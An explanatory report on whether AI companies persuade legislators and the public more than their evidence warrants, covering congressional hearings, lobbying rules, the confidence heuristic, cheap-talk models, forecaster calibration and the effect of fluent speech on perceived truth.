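# Persuasion asymmetries between AI developers and critics in public deliberation

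## What a persuasion asymmetry is, and the argument that it biases AI policy

A persuasion asymmetry exists when one speaker moves an audience more than another for reasons other than a difference in the evidence they offer. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence and people who want tighter limits on those companies both try to persuade legislators, journalists and voters. Many observers think the companies hold advantages that have little to do with the strength of their case, because their executives sound more confident, speak more smoothly, have more prestige and can afford more help.

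### A hearing with two witnesses

Suppose a Senate subcommittee is considering a bill that would require outside testing of powerful AI models before release, and it calls two witnesses. The chief executive of an AI company cites a careful study in which outside testing delayed useful products and caught few serious faults. A computer science professor who is critical of the industry cites an equally careful study, of the same size and design, in which outside testers caught faults that the companies had missed. The executive has rehearsed with a large staff and answers in short, certain sentences. The professor wrote her statement on the plane and qualifies most of what she says. By the end of the hearing, the senators have moved toward the executive's position.

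Suppose the senators start at 50% confidence that the bill would do more good than harm, and that the executive alone would have lowered this to 30% and the professor alone would have raised it to 60%. Someone who weighed only the two studies would have moved equally far in each direction and ended at 50%. In a simple model, each witness multiplies the odds by a fixed factor (3/7 for the executive, 3/2 for the professor), so the two together leave the senators at 39%, and the bill fails. The persuasion asymmetry is the gap between the sizes of the two factors, ignoring direction. On a logarithmic scale, the executive moved the senators about twice as far as the professor did.

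If the witnesses traded style, status and budget but each kept the same study, the same arithmetic would put the committee at 61%, and the bill would survive. The test for bias is whether the audience's conclusion would change if the two speakers swapped everything except their evidence. An asymmetry can exist without changing the conclusion. Had the senators started at 90%, they would have finished at 85% with the original witnesses and 93% after the swap, and they would have backed the bill either way.

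The test is hard to apply because status is sometimes informative. An executive may have watched a model fail in the company's own lab, and a senator has good reason to give him extra weight for that. So a changed verdict shows only that something besides the two studies influenced the committee. The result counts as bias if that other influence was a poor guide to the truth.

Budgets raise a different problem because one side's money may have paid for the research cited at a hearing. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work arguing that AI firms concentrate control over data and computing power and fund academic research. This influence changes which evidence exists, so swapping the two sides' budgets on the morning of the hearing wouldn't reveal it. Experimenters can give one script to two speakers, but no one can rerun a real hearing,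 so claims about actual committees have to rest on inference.

### What it is not

Having a stronger case is not a persuasion asymmetry. If the executive's study had been ten times larger than the professor's, the committee should have moved toward the executive's position. Information that only a company holds, such as test results from an unreleased model, is also an advantage in evidence, though it may be a good reason to make companies publish more.

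Access is also separate from persuasiveness, since it determines who gets to speak and how many people hear them. In September 2026 President Trump met AI executives at the White House and then spoke to reporters alongside the heads of Nvidia, Tesla and Meta, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Few critics get such access, but we can't tell from the invitation whether the executives changed anyone's mind. For online reach, *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) reports a median of 1,483 amplification points for posts on the business side and 220 for posts on the workers' side. That is a large gap in who gets heard, but it doesn't measure who convinces the people listening, and executives explaining layoffs are not all AI developers.

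Third, people confuse persuasion with getting their way. A company that opposes a bill can win without convincing anyone, because most bills fail anyway. Tran and colleagues cite a related caution from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a rule matching one group's preferences is not enough to establish regulatory capture. Regulatory capture means bending rules toward the industry they govern and away from the public interest.

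### Hearings, comments and lobbying

A congressional hearing is a session at which a House or Senate committee gathers information, normally in public and mostly by questioning witnesses. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) explains that witnesses must be invited by the committee, whose staff often interview candidates beforehand. Committees generally try to cover a range of views, but they may choose to hear only one. Senate rules let minority-party members call their own witnesses on at least one day, though senators rarely invoke the rule formally and the parties usually agree on the list between them. Witnesses make a statement and then take questions. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) notes that legislation need not draw on the testimony, and that the committee need not take up a bill afterwards.

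Public comments go to the executive branch. Congress passes broad statutes and leaves federal agencies to write the specific rules. An agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final version. Agencies also ask for comments before they have a rule to propose. The *Commenter's Checklist*, the government's advice to people filing through Regulations.gov, warns that the process is not a vote and that one well-supported comment may carry more weight than a thousand form letters. It also suggests that commenters mention their credentials, so status plays a part here too.

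The Lobbying Disclosure Act, reproduced in the U.S. Senate's *Definitions*, defines a lobbying contact as a communication to certain officials, on a client's behalf, about matters such as a bill, a rule or a federal contract. A lobbyist is someone who is paid for the work, makes more than one such contact, and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. Background research counts toward the 20% if its purpose is to support contacts. Firms and organisations above modest thresholds must register and file quarterly reports. For an organisation with its own lobbyists, the threshold is $16,000 of lobbying expenses in a quarter, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). GAO, Congress's watchdog agency, checks the reports against lobbyists' own records in an annual audit, *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026).

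Hearing testimony and written public comments do not count as lobbying contacts. The 20% rule also does not cover most chief executives. One who phones ten senators in a week and spends the rest of the quarter running the company is not legally a lobbyist.

Confidence and fluency help most in live testimony, while lobbying favours whoever can pay for staff. Written comments should favour evidence, so they are useful for seeing what case each side can make in writing.

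### Developers and critics

In this report, a developer is a company that builds advanced AI systems, or someone who speaks for it, its investors or its trade groups. A critic is someone who argues publicly for tighter limits on AI or against developers' claims. Real people don't fit these categories as neatly as the two invented witnesses do.

Companies disagree with one another and sometimes contradict their own past statements. Revell's *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (2026) described OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft raising alarms about AI safety; the "critics" in that headline were people worried that regulation would stifle innovation. When executives ask for regulation, they are developers making a critic's argument. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has moved the other way. *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces an account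 of Altman's first major hearing of Trump's second term, where he reversed an earlier position and called mandatory government approval before a model's release "disastrous". Thezvi guesses that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with a changed mood.

Individuals also cross the line between developers and critics. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) sorted the witnesses at six Senate hearings on AI oversight held in 2023 and 2024. Leach placed Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, two researchers known for warning about AI, under both academia and the technology industry, and listed Helen Toner, by then at Georgetown University, as "formerly" industry. More people have crossed since. By September 2026, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), AI researchers had resigned over safety concerns and some of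 the field's leaders were calling for stronger government oversight.

Critics also disagree about what the problem is. Some care most about present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and environmental damage from data centres, while others care most about future systems that could cause a catastrophe. Leach is in the first group, and her treatment of Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, shows the split. Russell signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. At one of the hearings he also put the value of artificial general intelligence, a machine that could match people across most cognitive work, at $14 quadrillion or more. Leach treats that figure as part of the executives' unproven story of enormous benefits. So a committee can hear from a critic and still leave many other critics feeling that the developers' side gained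 a witness.

### The argument that policy is biased

The case that persuasion asymmetries distort AI policy has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers speak with more confidence and fluency than critics, audiences credit them with more expertise, and they have more access and money.
2. Audiences respond to these things.
3. In AI policy, these things are poor guides to the truth.
4. Persuasion in hearings and in the media changes policy.
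5. So these advantages bias AI policy toward developers.

Premise 1 combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false. Developers have more money than most critics, but it doesn't follow that they sound more confident, and some people who warn of catastrophe sound very sure. Companies also don't seem to dominate in the evidence they cite. Tran and colleagues gathered 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal requests for input about AI and counted the sources in each. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea that industry captures regulators by supplying more information.

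That finding fits the bias argument better than it first appears to. If companies do as well as their opponents while citing less, something other than cited evidence must be helping them. But Tran and colleagues did not measure which comments influenced an agency, and the number of citations is a poor measure of their quality. Companies may also leave most of the citing to their trade associations.

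There is a large psychological literature on premise 2, including work on when listeners treat a confident speaker as a knowledgeable one. The evidence from the hearings is only suggestive. Altman told senators in 2023 that his company hoped its tools would one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems couldn't yet do so. At the next hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the caveat. Leach finds this pattern in several senators' remarks. But she didn't know what the senators believed beforehand, and Congress didn't need OpenAI to make it optimistic about technology. The New Republic's *AI Execs Are Demanding Government Support* complains of similar deference at a later hearing, where senators didn't ask the executives what artificial general intelligence was or what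 made their products essential to national security.

The claim of bias depends on premise 3. Confidence can be a good guide to accuracy when a speaker's record is public and results come quickly, as with a weather forecaster. But much of the argument over AI concerns systems that don't exist yet, the speakers often have a stake in the answer, and predictions can't be checked until long after the vote. If prestige still reflects real knowledge of how the systems work, the senators in the invented hearing were being sensible when they changed their minds after the swap.

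Premise 4 is the most open to doubt. Hearings are not binding. Agencies must consider comments, but Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Determining whether developers' persuasion has altered any particular AI law requires examining specific bills and rules.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires that the developers' advantages outweigh whatever advantages critics have. A biased process can still reach the right answer. Bias here means that the answer would have been different, or could easily have been, if the speakers had traded places.

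### Two rival views

Some people think critics now have the advantage. Developers have an obvious financial interest, so audiences discount their claims. A warning is also easier to remember than a reassurance, and it gains force when it comes from someone who has just quit the company. Legislators also remember social media. At a September 2023 hearing, described in the Brennan Center's *Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation*, technology executives assured senators that they had the will to fix problems within hours or days. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called Congress's record on social media "nearly an unmitigated disaster" and seemed unconvinced. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that three years later Hawley was pitching a bill to make technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents, at odds with much of his own party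 and the White House. This view keeps the structure of the bias argument but reverses premise 1, so any resulting bias in policy would be toward too much restriction.

Hawley is an awkward example, because he was a sceptic before the executives spoke. That points to the other rival view, that persuasion matters much less than either side thinks. On this account, legislators take their positions from their party, voters and donors, then choose witnesses who will voice them. The strongest evidence for this view comes from the aftermath of a closed meeting in September 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked the attendees, mostly technology chief executives with some civil society representatives, whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and all of them raised their hands. In September 2026, PBS News was still reporting that Congress had yet to agree on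 meaningful safeguards, and its *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described industry warnings running into "political intransigence in Washington".

Defenders of the bias argument interpret the same three years differently. Executives who raised their hands for "a role" did not commit to any rule. While Congress deliberated in 2023, a technology trade group warned senators that "overly broad and prescriptive regulation" could hand the lead to authoritarian rivals. The law did not pass, which is the outcome a company with that worry would want. On that reading, the executives got what mattered to them even though they lost the public argument for regulation. Telling the two accounts apart would require knowing what the companies asked for when a specific bill was under consideration, and whether anyone who voted on it had been undecided.

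## Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Listeners often can't tell how much a speaker knows, so they go by how confident the speaker sounds. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic. It works well in many settings. If one friend says the station is definitely to the left and another thinks it might be to the right, most people should go left. The argument that AI developers are more persuasive than their evidence justifies depends on settings where the heuristic misleads listeners.

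### Why the rule works between friends

Thomas and McFadyen introduced the confidence heuristic in 1995 as a game-theoretic idea, without an experiment. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with two friends choosing a restaurant. Ava's sister has eaten at both places and much preferred the Thai one. Ben knows nothing about either. Both friends would enjoy the Thai restaurant more, and both would rather eat together at either place than fail to agree. Ava will probably argue for the Thai restaurant more confidently than Ben argues for either one. If Ben defers to her, they both get the best outcome, even if Ava never mentions her sister.

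Thomas and McFadyen assumed that speakers express confidence in proportion to the strength of their information, and that listeners find confident statements more persuasive. They showed mathematically that if most people behave this way, two people who want the same result reliably reach the best joint choice. Ava and Ben are in a common-interest situation, where speaker and listener both gain if the listener ends up with a true belief. Using confidence this way is efficient there because Ava can convey how good her information is without conveying the information itself. This matters most when information is hard to put into words. A senator who questions an engineer for five minutes cannot absorb years of experience with AI models, so the senator has to rely partly on the engineer's confidence.

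Pulford and colleagues tested whether knowledge leads to confidence and confidence to persuasion by paying pairs of students to agree on the right answer. In the first experiment (56 students), each partner had a police-style composite picture of a culprit, and both looked at the same nine suspect photographs. On most rounds, one partner's composite closely resembled the culprit and the other's resembled nobody in particular. The partners could talk for two minutes but couldn't show each other their composites. Each earned 40p if both picked the culprit, 20p if both picked the same innocent person, and nothing if they disagreed.

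The better-informed partner felt more confident and prevailed on 61% of these rounds, against 32% for the other partner. In a pilot study, people who worked alone with the poor composites picked the culprit only 7% of the time. Students with the same composites picked the culprit 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner. Two further experiments, with 82 and 78 students, used an easier task, judging which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. The better-informed partner prevailed on 86% and 85% of rounds. In the last experiment, whether the pair talked in person or by instant message made no difference.

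The researchers varied the evidence and let confidence follow, so some of the persuasion may have come from reasons rather than tone. In the face task, partners described ears and eyebrows to each other. The shape task gave them much less to discuss, and some conversations were little more than one person suggesting "A" and the other agreeing. Partners with strong evidence suggested an answer first on 73% of rounds in that task, but whoever went first was more likely to get their way, whether their evidence was strong or weak. Among students with weak evidence, those with more dominant personalities also got their way more often. So even in this task, some people who knew little prevailed by behaving like people who knew more.

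A shared goal is also not enough by itself, because people can be sincerely wrong about how much they know. Fu, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2017), in *When Confidence and Competence Collide*, studied about 12,600 rounds of an online team game in which nobody had a reason to mislead their teammates. Each player guessed alone where some street-level images were taken and said how precise the guess was, and then the team settled on an answer by chat. More than half of the players misjudged their own precision, and the more confident players had more influence than equally accurate teammates. Teams whose most accurate member was less confident than their least accurate one did worse than similar teams whose members judged themselves correctly. Grabova (2023), in *Confidence and Communication*, makes the related point that when two people are trying to inform a third, the more skilful one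 should do the talking, but someone who overestimates their own skill may talk instead.

These cases lack calibration, the match between how sure a speaker sounds and how often the speaker is right. Waging Nonviolence's *What if activists could superforecast* (2016) gives the example of a weather forecaster who announces an 80% chance of rain on 100 different days and is accurate if it rains on 80 of them. A single dry day shows almost nothing about the forecaster's accuracy. Listeners can safely rely on the confidence heuristic when speakers are well calibrated and want what the listeners want, but both conditions are doubtful in a hearing on AI regulation.

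### When speaker and listener want different things

Pulford and colleagues illustrate the limits of confidence as a sign of knowledge with a used-car dealer who confidently says that a car is good for at least five more years. The dealer probably knows more than the customer, but the dealer's confidence is unlikely to persuade the customer because the two obviously want different things.

Economists study this problem as cheap talk, meaning statements that are free to make and that listeners cannot check at the time. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave the standard model, in which a better-informed sender advises a receiver whose decision affects both of them. In a simple version, a company knows how hazardous its models are on a scale from 0 to 1, and a committee thinks every level equally likely. The committee wants regulation exactly as strict as the hazard,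 so it would choose 0.6 for a hazard of 0.6. The company always wants regulation 0.1 less strict than that. If the committee believed exact reports, the company would understate every hazard by 0.1. The committee would come to expect this, the company would understate further, and the committee could no longer learn anything from exact reports.

The company can still report honestly in vaguer terms. In the most informative equilibrium, it says "low" when the hazard is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above 0.7. The committee understands this and sets strictness at the middle of each range, which is 0.35 after "low" and 0.85 after "high". A company with a hazard of exactly 0.7 wants strictness of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between the two words. Below 0.7 the company prefers "low" and above 0.7 it prefers "high", so it has no reason to misreport. If the company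 wanted regulation to be at least 0.25 less strict than the committee does, the committee would learn nothing from its reports. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that, under suitable assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), full honesty is possible when interests are identical, and talk is worthless when they are exactly opposed.

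The committee in this model loses information but isn't fooled, because it knows how biased the company is and discounts the company's claims accordingly. Its choices are right on average. A persuasion asymmetry therefore requires both a biased speaker and a listener who doesn't discount enough for the bias.

That mistake is easier to make about AI than about used cars because executives and senators both want to avoid a disaster, though executives bear more of the cost of a testing requirement. People also adjust their confidence to suit their interests without much prompting. In Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013), participants told a rival how well they thought they had done on an IQ test before the rival decided whether to compete against them. Men overstated their confidence when they stood to gain from deterring the rival, and both men and women understated it when they stood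 to gain from the rival competing.

Only some of what a company tells legislators is cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, at the other. A test result that outsiders can reproduce is close to verifiable disclosure. An assurance that next year's model will be safe is close to cheap talk, and audiences may have to judge such claims mostly by the speaker's tone.

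### The arithmetic of a confident claim

Suppose a senator is 50% confident that a proposed testing rule would do more harm than good, and an executive says with complete assurance that it would. The senator assumes that speakers sound sure 80% of the time when they are right and 20% of the time when they are wrong. A confident claim is then four times as likely from a speaker who is right as from one who is wrong. This number is the likelihood ratio, and under Bayes' rule the senator should multiply the odds by it:

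new odds = old odds × (chance of sounding sure if right ÷ chance of sounding sure if wrong)

Odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1, so the senator's belief rises from 50% to 80%.

But this executive speaks for a company with a stake in the outcome, and sounds sure 95% of the time when right and 85% when wrong. The true ratio is 95/85, or about 1.12, so the senator's belief should have risen only to 53%. A speaker who always sounds equally sure, as some chatbots do, has a ratio of 1, and listeners should ignore the tone.

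The executive's hedges, on the other hand, are very informative. This executive hedges 5% of the time when right and 15% of the time when wrong, so a hedged claim has a likelihood ratio of one third and should lower the senator's belief from 50% to 25%. If real executives are similar, Sam Altman's caveat to senators in 2023 that current systems couldn't yet help cure cancer deserved more attention than his hope that future systems would.

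A careful critic then says that the rule would probably do more good than harm. She makes such a hedged claim 40% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, so her claim should get a ratio of 4. The senator hears doubt and gives it 1.5. A senator who strictly applied the 80/20 assumption would go lower, to 0.25, and count her hedge as evidence against her own claim. If the two statements are independent, the senator divides the critic's ratio by the executive's to get the odds that the critic's side is right.

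| What the senator gets right | Ratio for executive | Ratio for critic | Belief in the critic's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speaker | 4 | 1.5 | 27% |
| The critic only | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| The executive only | 1.12 | 1.5 | 57% |
| Both speakers | 1.12 | 4 | 78% |

The senator ends up at 27% when 78% is warranted. Learning to discount confident executives would fix a bit more than half of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from undervaluing the careful speaker. The arithmetic isn't specific to companies. If an activist had the 95/85 habit and a company scientist hedged carefully, the same senator would end up too favourable to restriction.

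### Whether listeners reward overconfidence

The senator's numbers are made up, so how much this matters depends on how closely real listeners resemble the senator. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students saw two fictional financial advisers' judgments of how likely several stocks were to rise. In all three, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser to the reasonably well calibrated one. They also thought the overconfident adviser knew more. In the third experiment, the advisers' confidence influenced how many correct calls students thought each had made.

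The effect of confidence might depend on the speaker's status. In 2010 Karmarkar and Tormala reported that certainty helps non-experts, while experts persuade better by admitting doubt, but the finding hasn't held up well. If it were right, a famous AI executive would gain little from sounding sure, and a cautious professor would be using the best tactic available to her. A registered replication with 1,018 participants, whose design was fixed in advance, repeated one of the original experiments, in which people read a restaurant recommendation from an expert or a non-expert who sounded certain or uncertain. Certainty helped the experts (d = 0.28, where d is the difference in standard deviations) and had a smaller, statistically unclear effect for non-experts (d = 0.10).

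The overall effect was d = 0.18, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.36. With an effect this small, a random person who read the review that expressed certainty would be more persuaded than a random person who read the uncertain one about 55% of the time. This is much weaker than the effect in the worked example, though a restaurant review also contains information besides the reviewer's tone.

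Some listeners react in the opposite way. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, measured how reflective people were with a short test of whether they override an intuitive wrong answer. Less reflective people took a forecaster's high confidence as a sign of expertise. More reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the context suggested that the outcome was nearly certain. Forecasters also seemed more expert when their confidence varied between predictions, even if this lowered their average confidence. Similarly, *Expert witness confidence and juror personality* (2009) reports that moderately confident expert witnesses were the most credible. It's unclear how well this generalises. Price and Stone's results differ on one detail, since students who enjoyed thinking hard seemed to like the overconfident adviser more.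 Both results could be right, because enjoying thought and catching one's own mistakes are different traits.

If senators and their staff are mostly reflective in Palmeira and Heath's sense, a professor who is sure about some things and openly unsure about others may do better than the simple heuristic predicts. Attitudes to modest experts also seem changeable. Researchers writing in Scientific American describe an experiment in which 240 managers with hiring experience watched a video and then reviewed a job application from a sustainability specialist. Some applications presented the candidate as highly assured, others as open about their limitations. The video the managers watched affected how expert they judged the candidate to be. The researchers don't yet know whether such changes last for weeks or months, and hiring a specialist is quite different from deciding whom to believe about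 a bill.

### What happens when a confident speaker is wrong

The strongest evidence against a lasting advantage for confident speakers comes from experiments in which the audience learns that the speaker made a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, had people judge witnesses in fictional court cases. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes the two experiments. In the first, 48 students read a transcript in which the key witness was either certain or unsure, and either did or didn't get a time wrong by an hour and a half. The students found the certain witness more credible when there was no error, but the unsure witness more credible when there was one. In the second, 103 people compared a confident and an unsure witness who disagreed about a car accident.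 They believed the confident witness at first, but switched to the unsure one after learning that both had misremembered something else from that day.

In related work, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney suggest this happens because people presume confidence is a valid cue until they see evidence about the speaker's calibration, and then use that evidence instead. On this view, listeners sensibly start with something like the senator's 80/20 assumption and revise it when they learn more.

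Listeners care about whether a speaker had good grounds for being sure, sometimes more than about whether the speaker was right. *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) reports two online experiments with a confident and an unsure witness to a car accident. In one experiment, 63% of the 108 participants at first believed the confident witness. This fell to 22% when they learned that both witnesses had named the wrong passenger, and returned to 63% when they learned that the passenger had an identical twin, which made the mistake understandable. In the other experiment, both witnesses were right, but belief in the confident witness fell from 74% to 49% when participants learned that neither witness could have seen the passenger's face.

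This is only partly reassuring for AI policy, because critics whose confident warnings fail and executives whose confident promises fail can recover with a good explanation, and one is usually available. A critic can say that the company changed course because of the warning, and an executive can say that a competitor's release forced a change of plan. Participants in the experiment knew for certain that the twin existed, whereas legislators normally hear the excuse from the person it benefits.

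Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested how feedback on advisers' accuracy changes the effect of their confidence. Participants estimated people's weights from photographs, received an adviser's estimate, and could then revise their own. The researchers made advisers either confident (95% sure on average) or unsure (30%), and either always right or always wrong in the rounds with feedback. In the first study (184 people), participants learned the true weight after each of these rounds. Confidence slightly raised the credibility of accurate advisers, from 3.67 to 4.00 on a five-point scale, and lowered the credibility of inaccurate ones from 2.84 to 2.23. It had no detectable effect on how far participants moved toward the advice, which depended on the adviser's accuracy.

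The second study, with 377 people, varied access to feedback. Some participants got it free, some got none, and some could buy it each round for one lottery ticket. The numbers below are the average fraction of the distance to the adviser's estimate that participants moved.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not statistically significant) |
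| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| One lottery ticket per check | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Without feedback, an adviser's confidence made a large difference but accuracy made none. When participants had to give up a ticket to get feedback, they did so only 22% of the time. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser ever did so, compared with 53% of those with an unsure adviser. This is perhaps the most worrying result in the literature on confidence, because it means that the speakers who most need checking are checked least. Confidence had no effect, however, on the participants who bought feedback, though they chose to check and may have been less impressionable anyway.

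### How soon anyone can check a forecast about AI

In the weight-guessing studies, the truth arrived within seconds. Claims about AI take very different lengths of time to check.

Claims about what AI systems will be able to do are among the quicker ones to check. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people between June and October 2022, including experts in relevant fields and superforecasters, who have a proven record in forecasting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 questions had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well, both clearly beat educated members of the public, and both underestimated AI progress. People who were sure that AI progress would be fast were therefore closer to the truth than the cautious forecasters, which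 is a reason not to dismiss confident talk about AI as hype. This doesn't favour developers over critics, because many of the critics who fear catastrophe also predicted fast progress.

Even these answers took almost three years, longer than the two-year life of a Congress. The next large batch arrives in 2030. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute expects those questions to show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risks. The institute has also started a three-year panel, described in *Introducing LEAP*, that regularly records AI experts' probability estimates.

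A single resolved forecast is also weak evidence about calibration. Suppose a speaker always claims to be 90% sure, and a staffer wants to know whether the speaker is right 90% of the time or only 60%. One correct forecast favours 90% by a ratio of just 1.5 to 1. Six correct forecasts out of ten would favour 60% by about 22 to 1. A modest public record would therefore be enough to expose serious overconfidence, but it has to contain dated claims that can clearly fail, and most testimony contains few of those.

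Claims about a bill's effects are hard to check. If an executive says that a testing requirement would cripple American companies and the bill then fails, nobody finds out whether the executive was right. If the bill passes, people can argue for years about what would have happened without it.

Experience barely tests claims about catastrophe until it is too late. Suppose one speaker puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within twenty years at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. Twenty years without one would favour the second speaker by a likelihood ratio of only 1.11 (0.999 divided by 0.9), about as much evidence as the senator should have taken from the executive's tone.

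Short-range records may still help in assessing long-range judgment. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) analysed 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy fell faster with time on the topics where expertise had not improved shorter-range forecasts. If AI forecasting follows the same pattern, a legislator could reasonably give extra weight to people whose two-year forecasts have been accurate, while expecting even their accuracy to fall at longer ranges. The researchers also propose that rival schools of thought stake their reputations on jointly chosen questions, which would give developers and critics a joint record.

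Frequent scoring probably helps forecasters as well as their audience. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2016) covers a three-year tournament in which thousands of people predicted hundreds of events, and their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*, by contrast, describes an older long-term study in which people often struggled to beat simple statistical models, even within their own expertise. The tournament's organisers had designed the questions and interactions to improve forecasts, so the results show what people can do under good conditions.

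Checking doesn't make speakers fully honest, however. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who wants only to seem well informed and whose audience eventually sees the outcome. This expert typically does not want to report exactly what they know, and the audience can learn only part of it. For instance, an expert whose private information points to an unlikely outcome may shade the report toward what everyone already expects, because they would look incompetent if an unusual prediction turned out wrong.

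### Competition and fame

When people compete to be heard, most of those heard can end up overconfident, even if each listener favors overconfident speakers only slightly. In Radzevick and Moore's *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), participants sold advice to other participants. Advisers were overconfident even when each had one assigned customer, and overconfidence helped them sell. Advisers who had to compete with other sellers were more overconfident, including when some advisers were better than others. New Scientist's account of Moore's work, quoted in Bakadesuyo's *Being An Expert Doesn’t Make You Look Like An Expert. This Does* (2011), adds that people preferred confident advisers enough to forgive a poor track record. This seems to conflict with the courtroom experiments. The results may differ because buyers of advice see a series of partial misses, which are less striking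 than a witness's single clear mistake.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock found something similar outside the laboratory, using forecasts he collected from 284 political experts over roughly two decades. The experts whom the media sought out most were more overconfident and less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. He attributed this largely to their style of thinking. Experts who explain everything with one big idea tell clean, quotable stories, but they forecast worse than experts who combine many considerations and keep qualifying their conclusions. It isn't fully clear from the data whether journalists choose bold experts or fame makes experts bolder. Tetlock also studied political commentators, not people who build the systems they talk about.

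Both patterns could apply to AI, but they don't clearly favour developers. A chief executive competes for investors, customers and staff, who mostly can't check claims about future products, and this looks a lot like the market that Radzevick and Moore set up. But executives appear at hearings largely because of their position. Critics seldom have a comparable position, so journalists and committee staff have more room to choose them for how they sound. A researcher who says the risk of catastrophe is perhaps 5% and depends on several things is a less attractive guest than one who says everyone will die. So the critics the public hears may be about as confident as the executives. Developers probably gain most from confidence when they face a careful academic, as in the invented hearing, and least when they face a critic who got airtime by being certain.

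## Fluent speech and the feeling of truth

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for the ease with which people take in a message. Listeners can mistake this ease for a sign that the message is true or that its speaker is competent. Fluency differs from confidence. A forecaster can be fluent but tentative, saying in one clear, practised sentence that it will probably rain, and an engineer can lose her place twice while insisting that a bridge will fall down.

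The professor in the invented hearing, who wrote her statement on the plane, used caveats that made her sound unsure and her sentences harder to follow. With a week of rehearsal, she could have made her sentences clearer without changing her conclusions. So if fluency persuades people by itself, some of the developers' supposed advantage is just better preparation.

### How ease turns into belief

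Schwarz (2020) reviews many causes that make a message easy to process. Some affect how easily people see or hear it, and others how easily they grasp its meaning. Some of these causes, such as sharp print, have nothing to do with truth, but others, such as a coherent argument, do. On the usual account, this ease produces a mild, pleasant feeling that the message fits. People notice the feeling more than its cause, so they attribute it to whatever they are thinking about. A listener wondering whether a claim is true takes the ease as a sign of truth, and one judging the speaker takes it as a sign of competence. Schwarz adds that people also read it as a sign that a view is popular or that a risk is low.

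Fluent claims often seem true because they feel familiar. The essay *on judgments of truth & beauty* cites the psychologist Leon Festinger's observation that people judge truth partly by what others believe. When a claim is easy to process, it feels familiar, so people suppose they have heard it before and that many others accept it. Text that is hard to process can feel unfamiliar, which is sometimes an advantage. In an experiment described in the essay, people thought a product was more innovative when its description was in a hard-to-read font.

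Psychologists disagree about whether repeated statements seem truer because of a feeling of ease. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival explanation, in which repetition strengthens the connections in memory between the things a statement mentions, and people judge the statement by how coherent these connections are.

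Treating ease as a clue to truth is often reasonable. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, point out that people mostly tell each other things they believe, and that a fact has one true version but many possible false ones. The true version should therefore come up more often than any particular false one. Ease stops being a reliable clue when someone can pay to have a claim repeated.

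### Legible print and repeated statements

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether legibility affects how true a statement seems by changing the colour of text on a white screen. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some were in strong blue or red and others in paler or less visible colours. The students judged the less visible statements true at about the rate expected by chance, and the highly visible ones significantly more often.

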